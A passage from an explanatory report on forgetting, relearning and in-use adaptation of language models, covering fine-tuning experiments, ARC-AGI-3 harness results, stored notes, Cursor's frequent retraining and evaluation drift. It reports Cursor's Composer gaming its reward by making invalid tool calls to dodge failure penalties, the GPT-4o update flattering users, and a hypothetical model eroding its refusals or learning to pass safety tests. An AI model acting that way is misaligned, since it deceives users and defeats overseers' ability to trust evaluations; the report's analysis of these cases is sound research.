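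The network also normalises each internal state, rescaling it to a fixed length. If the part specific to a fact has length 1 and the shared shift has length s, the specific part shrinks to 1/√(1 + s²) of the total. At s = 3, this is 0.32. Shrinking it helps at first, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift drowns out correct information, so training reverses it. In their equation, the shift grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

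σγₛ − sγᵢ

σ is the length of the specific part. γₛ and γᵢ measure how much the shared direction and the specific parts, respectively, favour the right answers to the new facts. γₛ soon falls to about zero, while γᵢ starts negative and becomes positive as the network learns. The same reversal brings back the old facts, but small changes specific to each one keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

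Two results from the transformer support this account. Subtracting the average change in the logits of the old facts removed the collapse entirely. Varying the learning rate and batch size moved the low point from step 34 to step 100, but the transformer had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then.

The team also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on 422 real facts. It recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. The table shows its recall of these facts after fine-tuning on new facts, and after the team then removed the strongest single direction from the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix.

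| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | With that direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products and their makers | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products and their makers | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during fine-tuning. The researchers' explanation is that a product's type hints at its maker's type, so the shared direction stays useful and training does not reverse it. The edit shows that the model still held most of the old facts.

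Removing the direction also lowered recall of the new facts, from 100% to 66% for the products at step 400. But the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, whereas the unedited model recalled 72% of them when it had learned 66% of the new ones, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training.

### Recovery before a document returns

In 2024, Yanlai Yang and colleagues described another kind of recovery without replay. They fine-tuned language models on a series of documents, one at a time, and repeated the series in the same order. As expected, the loss on a document rose while the model trained on others. But after several cycles, the loss began to fall again shortly before the model reached that document again. They called this "anticipatory recovery" and found that it was more robust in larger models.

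The models did not see the document during that part of the cycle, so the improvement depended on what they had kept from earlier cycles. This may happen because repeated training in a fixed order links neighbouring documents in the weights, so that training on one partly restores performance on the next. Measuring recovery only from when the document returns would miss this earlier improvement and make the remaining recovery look faster than it was.

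### How long savings last

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found that relearning is not always faster than learning from scratch, which suggests that old knowledge does not always stay in the weights. They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. The lowest level determines which tokens can stand next to each other, and the highest links the two halves of a sequence. In the main experiment, each symbol had six equally likely rules for expanding it into a pair of lower-level symbols. They then fine-tuned the transformer on text that used only three of the six.

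The transformer soon stopped generating the deleted rules almost entirely, but it could still interpret them. When the researchers replaced a permitted rule in the context with a deleted one that meant the same thing, the transformer's internal representation hardly changed. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it began to fail.

The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate, η. After t steps, a weight has moved a distance proportional to ηt if every update moves it in the same direction, or η√t if the directions are random. Tripling the learning rate should therefore suppress the rules three times sooner if a steady gradient is responsible, and destroy the representations nine times sooner if random noise is responsible. Tests at three learning rates matched both predictions. Pulling the weights back towards their original values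 could preserve the representations, while weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could destroy the representations sooner.

Luo and colleagues measured savings by switching training back to the full grammar at different points in fine-tuning. They counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of the rules the transformer generated at each level (their share in the full grammar is 50%). The table compares these step counts with those for learning from scratch.

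| Level of rule | Soon after the rules disappear from the output | After the longest fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | Slower than from scratch | Slower than from scratch |
| 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower than from scratch |
| 4 | Faster, by the largest factor | Faster, by less than before |

Relearning took longer at every level as fine-tuning went on. The simplest rules had negative savings from every starting point. These results come from a single run, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, but they are evidence against savings being a general property of neural networks.

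Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, so losing them can't be the only cause. Fine-tuning also keeps making the deleted rules less probable, and relearning has to reverse that drop. With two possible tokens and plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 1, each observation narrows the gap between their logits by at most 2. A token with a probability of one in a million would need about seven observations to return to roughly even odds, which is where an untrained model starts. A simple rule takes so little time to learn from scratch that these extra steps can outweigh any time saved by having learned it before.

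The team found a similar loss of savings in a 34-million-parameter model that learned English and French and then trained only on English. By step 100 of the English-only training, it no longer wrote French well. When the researchers retrained it on both languages from that step, its French recovered almost immediately. When they began retraining from step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as for a model that had only ever learned English. That English-only model still learned French faster than an untrained one, so the general savings remained after those specific to French had almost gone.

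The speech models, by contrast, kept their advantage through full training in the second language. French speech may use many of the low-level sound features that German helped form, so further training would tend to preserve them. Training on English text alone would do much less to preserve a model's French. This could explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different kinds of model and data.

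### Telling relearning from new learning

Suppose the company returns to its old logging convention and the coding assistant recovers after a few updates. The best control would be a copy of the assistant with the same training except for the old convention. Such a copy rarely exists for a large model, but a developer could instead time how quickly the same assistant learns an invented convention of similar difficulty. If it learns both equally fast, its speed comes from general ability and not from having seen the old convention. The comparison should also adjust for any difference in starting accuracy, as Zhou's did, because higher starting accuracy alone shortens recovery time.

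If the convention used arbitrary codes for different errors, the developer could also retrain the assistant on half of the codes and test it on the other half. Arbitrary codes can't be worked out from one another, so if accuracy on the other half rises by more than better formatting or a narrower range of guesses can explain, the assistant must have kept those codes. In their simple network, Palit and colleagues found that replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the facts they never replayed from 17% to 50%. Final accuracy on those facts rose only from 54% to 62%, because replay did little to stop the slow loss of individual facts.

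Slow relearning is weaker evidence of forgetting than fast relearning is of retention. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier could still identify the deleted rules' meaning from the transformer's activations after relearning had slowed. An assistant that is slow to readopt its old convention may therefore still have it in its weights, and may be slow mainly because it has to unlearn the newer one.

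## What deployed models and agents show

Deployed language models adapt mainly through their context and through notes that software saves from earlier sessions. Their weights normally change only when the developer releases a new version, although at least one company has retrained models on its users' behaviour several times a day. There is now good evidence that the best models can learn an unfamiliar environment within a session. For saved notes and retraining, developers have mostly compared average performance before and after a change to the system, so their figures don't show how fast the system would recover from a distribution shift.

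### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that test how well a model handles an unfamiliar environment. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine lessons from earlier ones.

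The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge gives little help. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

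The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. For each level it finishes, the model receives

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level, and a is the model's own number. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1.

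If people need 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 20, the model scores 25% for that level. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it scores 10%.

The number of actions a model takes roughly measures its recovery time, since a model that works out the rules quickly wastes fewer moves. But the count also includes the moves needed to carry out the solution. ARC Prize estimates how many moves human players use to explore by comparing the best first attempts with the fewest moves possible for someone who already knows the game. The official test also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that would have worked out the level slowly gets the same zero as one that would never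 have worked it out.

Later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game build on the earlier ones and are not meant to overturn them. The benchmark therefore tests the shift from a model's training data to a new game, but provides little evidence about recovery when familiar rules change.

### Scores from March to November 2026

When ARC Prize released the games, the best frontier model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for frontier models, according to the April version of the paper. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

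Several newer models have also scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November. The list doesn't name the harness, but its GPT-6 score of 99.95% matches Astra's Provider Adapter score, so the November figures shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

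Some models that do well on ARC Prize's older puzzles still fail at the games. In those puzzles, the model must infer a hidden rule from a few worked examples and apply it. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on the first set of puzzles, 81.7% on the harder second set and 2.55% on the games. Inferring a rule from examples someone else chose may be easier than gathering evidence by acting. The older puzzles may also be more familiar to the models. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid although the prompt did not specify them, which ARC Prize took as a sign that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

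### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that it fits in the context.

In July, OpenAI had studied how these features affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell Sol could see at most the last 42 grids.

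When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes. These scores can't be compared directly with those on the semi-private games, where Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. The April paper describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's results, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

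ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores are percentages on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at full effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit may come from better handling of the history. Confirming this would require testing the two features separately.

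The gap is strong evidence that a frozen model's ability to adapt can depend on what the surrounding software keeps. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning, since a learner that loses its earlier observations and the conclusions it drew from them has to start again from what it knew before the game.

Keeping more information might help less when the rules change. What a player learns early in these games generally stays true, so there is little reason to forget it. In the experiments by Rød and colleagues, when the rule did change, old examples in the context increased the error. A summary could also increase the error if it kept an outdated rule.

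According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by arguing that a standard setup without provider-specific settings is the fairest way to compare models. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own launch coverage, mixed them up by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

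Other harnesses include strategies that people devised for particular games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0.0% on another. Without it, the model scored 0.0% on both. Neither game was among the three ARC Prize lists, so the harness seems to have worked on one new game and failed on the other. ARC Prize, however, concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

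### Better models and adaptation within a model

The scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months across three different models, Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Astra. Each had fixed weights while it played, so the rise does not show a model adapting. The later models could learn more of the games, or learn them with fewer actions, but the scores don't show why.

The newer models may be better at learning from their context. They may also have trained on more games like these, since a developer could generate large numbers of them. A model's score would then partly reflect familiarity with this kind of task and overstate how well the model learns a new one. ARC Prize tries to reduce this effect by testing general-purpose models on games it keeps private, but a private game can still resemble one from training.

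Some of the improvement could come from reading the grid more accurately. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception rather than planning determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The April paper took a different view of frontier models, because they could solve some games through the same text interface when given the right harness. Both papers could be right about different systems. The newer one distinguishes frontier models from entries to the offline competition, which have one GPU, nine hours and no network access. A system that misreads its input could seem slow to adapt even if it learns well from what it perceives.

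ARC Prize's analysis of Astra shows in more detail how a model learns within a session. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models usually either failed to understand how a game worked or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected them to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

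Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording details such as the coordinates of each control and the direction the player was facing. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed. This checking is the clearest sign of error-driven updating in these results, although ARC Prize doesn't report how often a wrong prediction made Astra revise its rules, or how many moves the revision took.

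### Notes that last between sessions

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can draw on earlier conversations by looking up stored text, without any change to their weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, explains that Claude's software keeps chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would a web link or an attached file.

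Coding agents work similarly. Anthropic's Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and can also save notes based on a developer's corrections. If a company uses an unusual logging call, one line in that file could stop the assistant from getting it wrong in every session. But if the company later changed the call, the old line would keep causing errors until someone, or the assistant itself, corrected it. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when agents with past attempts in their context skipped checks that a new task required.

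Anthropic has measured some benefit from stored notes. In September 2025 it reported that automatically removing stale material from the context improved results on an internal search test by 29%, and that adding a memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. The test measured success on long tasks, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent recovers when one of its notes becomes wrong.

### Retraining on users' behaviour

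Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has used its customers' behaviour to retrain models unusually often. Its Tab model suggests a developer's next edit. In September 2025 Cursor described training it on whether people accept the suggestions. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

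0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting enough data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, developers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before. The improvement seems to have come mostly from making fewer bad suggestions.

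In March 2026 Cursor reported similar training for Composer, the model behind its coding agent, with a new version about every five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also exploited flaws in the reward. Cursor initially left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

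With intervals this short, a model could in principle learn a new library or convention within a day. Cursor's reports don't show this happening. They compare model versions in ordinary use, but don't identify when a library or convention changed or count the updates the model needed to recover. Cursor could measure recovery by choosing a date when a popular library changed and tracking the acceptance rate for code that uses it over the next several model versions. It would also need to track the rate for code that uses other libraries, to separate recovery from general improvement.

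User feedback can also push a model in a harmful direction. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

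OpenAI had trained the model before releasing it, and the weights didn't change in response to each conversation. OpenAI did not describe the change as relearning after a distribution shift. The case is relevant here because it shows how user approval differs from prediction error, which is measured against the next word in an existing text. A thumbs-up may reward an answer that is pleasant but wrong. Cursor's acceptance data could have the same weakness, since developers sometimes accept buggy code.

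### Weights that change during use

Updating a model's weights during conversations would remove the wait for the next version. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but developers don't seem to have adopted them for widely used general-purpose assistants. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) noted that this kind of learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models. No major developer appears to have announced it since, although companies disclose little about how their systems work.

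The obvious reason for caution is that strangers would help train the model. Transformer says malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Companies can instead keep the model fixed and add small sets of trainable weights, which protects the original knowledge. This works for minor changes but less well for large new skills.

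### Is a long context enough?

Some people in the field think deployed models may not need weight updates, because in-context learning will become good enough. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, presents this case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and then argues against it. New employees often take six months to become useful, but a model that could hold six months of experience in its context could learn the job there. Training may be very inefficient, but the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the model's ability to learn within a session is what matters.

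Context windows are still far too short for six months of raw experience. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 12,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens would hold about two working weeks of continuous speech. Six months would take about 12 million, not counting what the employee reads or sees. Compaction can make room, but it will lose some detail.

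Longer context windows would not resolve all of Patel's objections. Reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical simulators, and nobody can rerun an election or a court case like that. A model in such fields would have to learn from a few unrepeatable experiences, and Patel doubts that practice in simulators will teach it to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a model may get worse when it serves longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skills don't carry over well from short tasks to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

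He also objects that what models learn while serving users never gets back into the weights, even though this use takes, by his estimate, 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power. Storing it all as text would not scale, and he thinks people generalise well partly because they compress experience into their weights. Cursor's retraining shows that some of what models learn in use already reaches the weights, though in batches and for one kind of work.

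People at Anthropic have been more optimistic. In August 2025, Transformer reports, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In these remarks, neither said whether the solution would use context or weights, so the prediction is hard to check. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the world even without continual learning.

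Context seems to work well over short periods. With its weights fixed, Astra learned new games in fewer actions than most people, but people who solved these games typically needed only about eight minutes. Context also did better than weight updates on three of the four task streams in the agent study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, but the longest stream had only 44 tasks. Patel's argument is about months of work, so settling it would take an experiment of that length, preferably one in which some of the job's rules change.

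### When an evaluation goes out of date

If a model learned while in use, its pre-release test results might become outdated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. After release, it learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers with good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate users, so it gradually refuses less often. The pre-release report no longer describes its behaviour, even though nobody has attacked it.

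The essay argues that this is hard to prevent because the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else. A model that is tested continuously could learn from the tests how to pass them. Testing could also be too slow. If a company released a new version every five hours, a week-long safety evaluation would finish more than 30 versions late.

The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone tests it again, keeping logs of what it learned, and storing safety behaviours in a part of the model that doesn't update. Evaluators might also check whether the internal features that produce refusals remain after each update. The essay concedes that none of these remedies is fully developed. A limit on drift would be particularly hard to set, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect. Palit and colleagues,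 for example, restored many of a model's old facts with a small edit.

A developer that saves earlier versions of a model can undo harmful learning by going back to one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The essay may therefore overstate the difficulty when it compares removing a bad pattern from the weights to brain surgery, while noting that anyone can delete a bad document from a database. But going back also discards anything useful the model has learned since, and it works only after someone has noticed the harm.

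Fixed weights don't guarantee a valid evaluation either. The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

An evaluation can also go out of date without any change to the weights. Someone who tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what the same model could do with its reasoning and history preserved. A new memory feature or a longer context could have a similar effect, so evaluators need to know about changes to the software as well as to the model.
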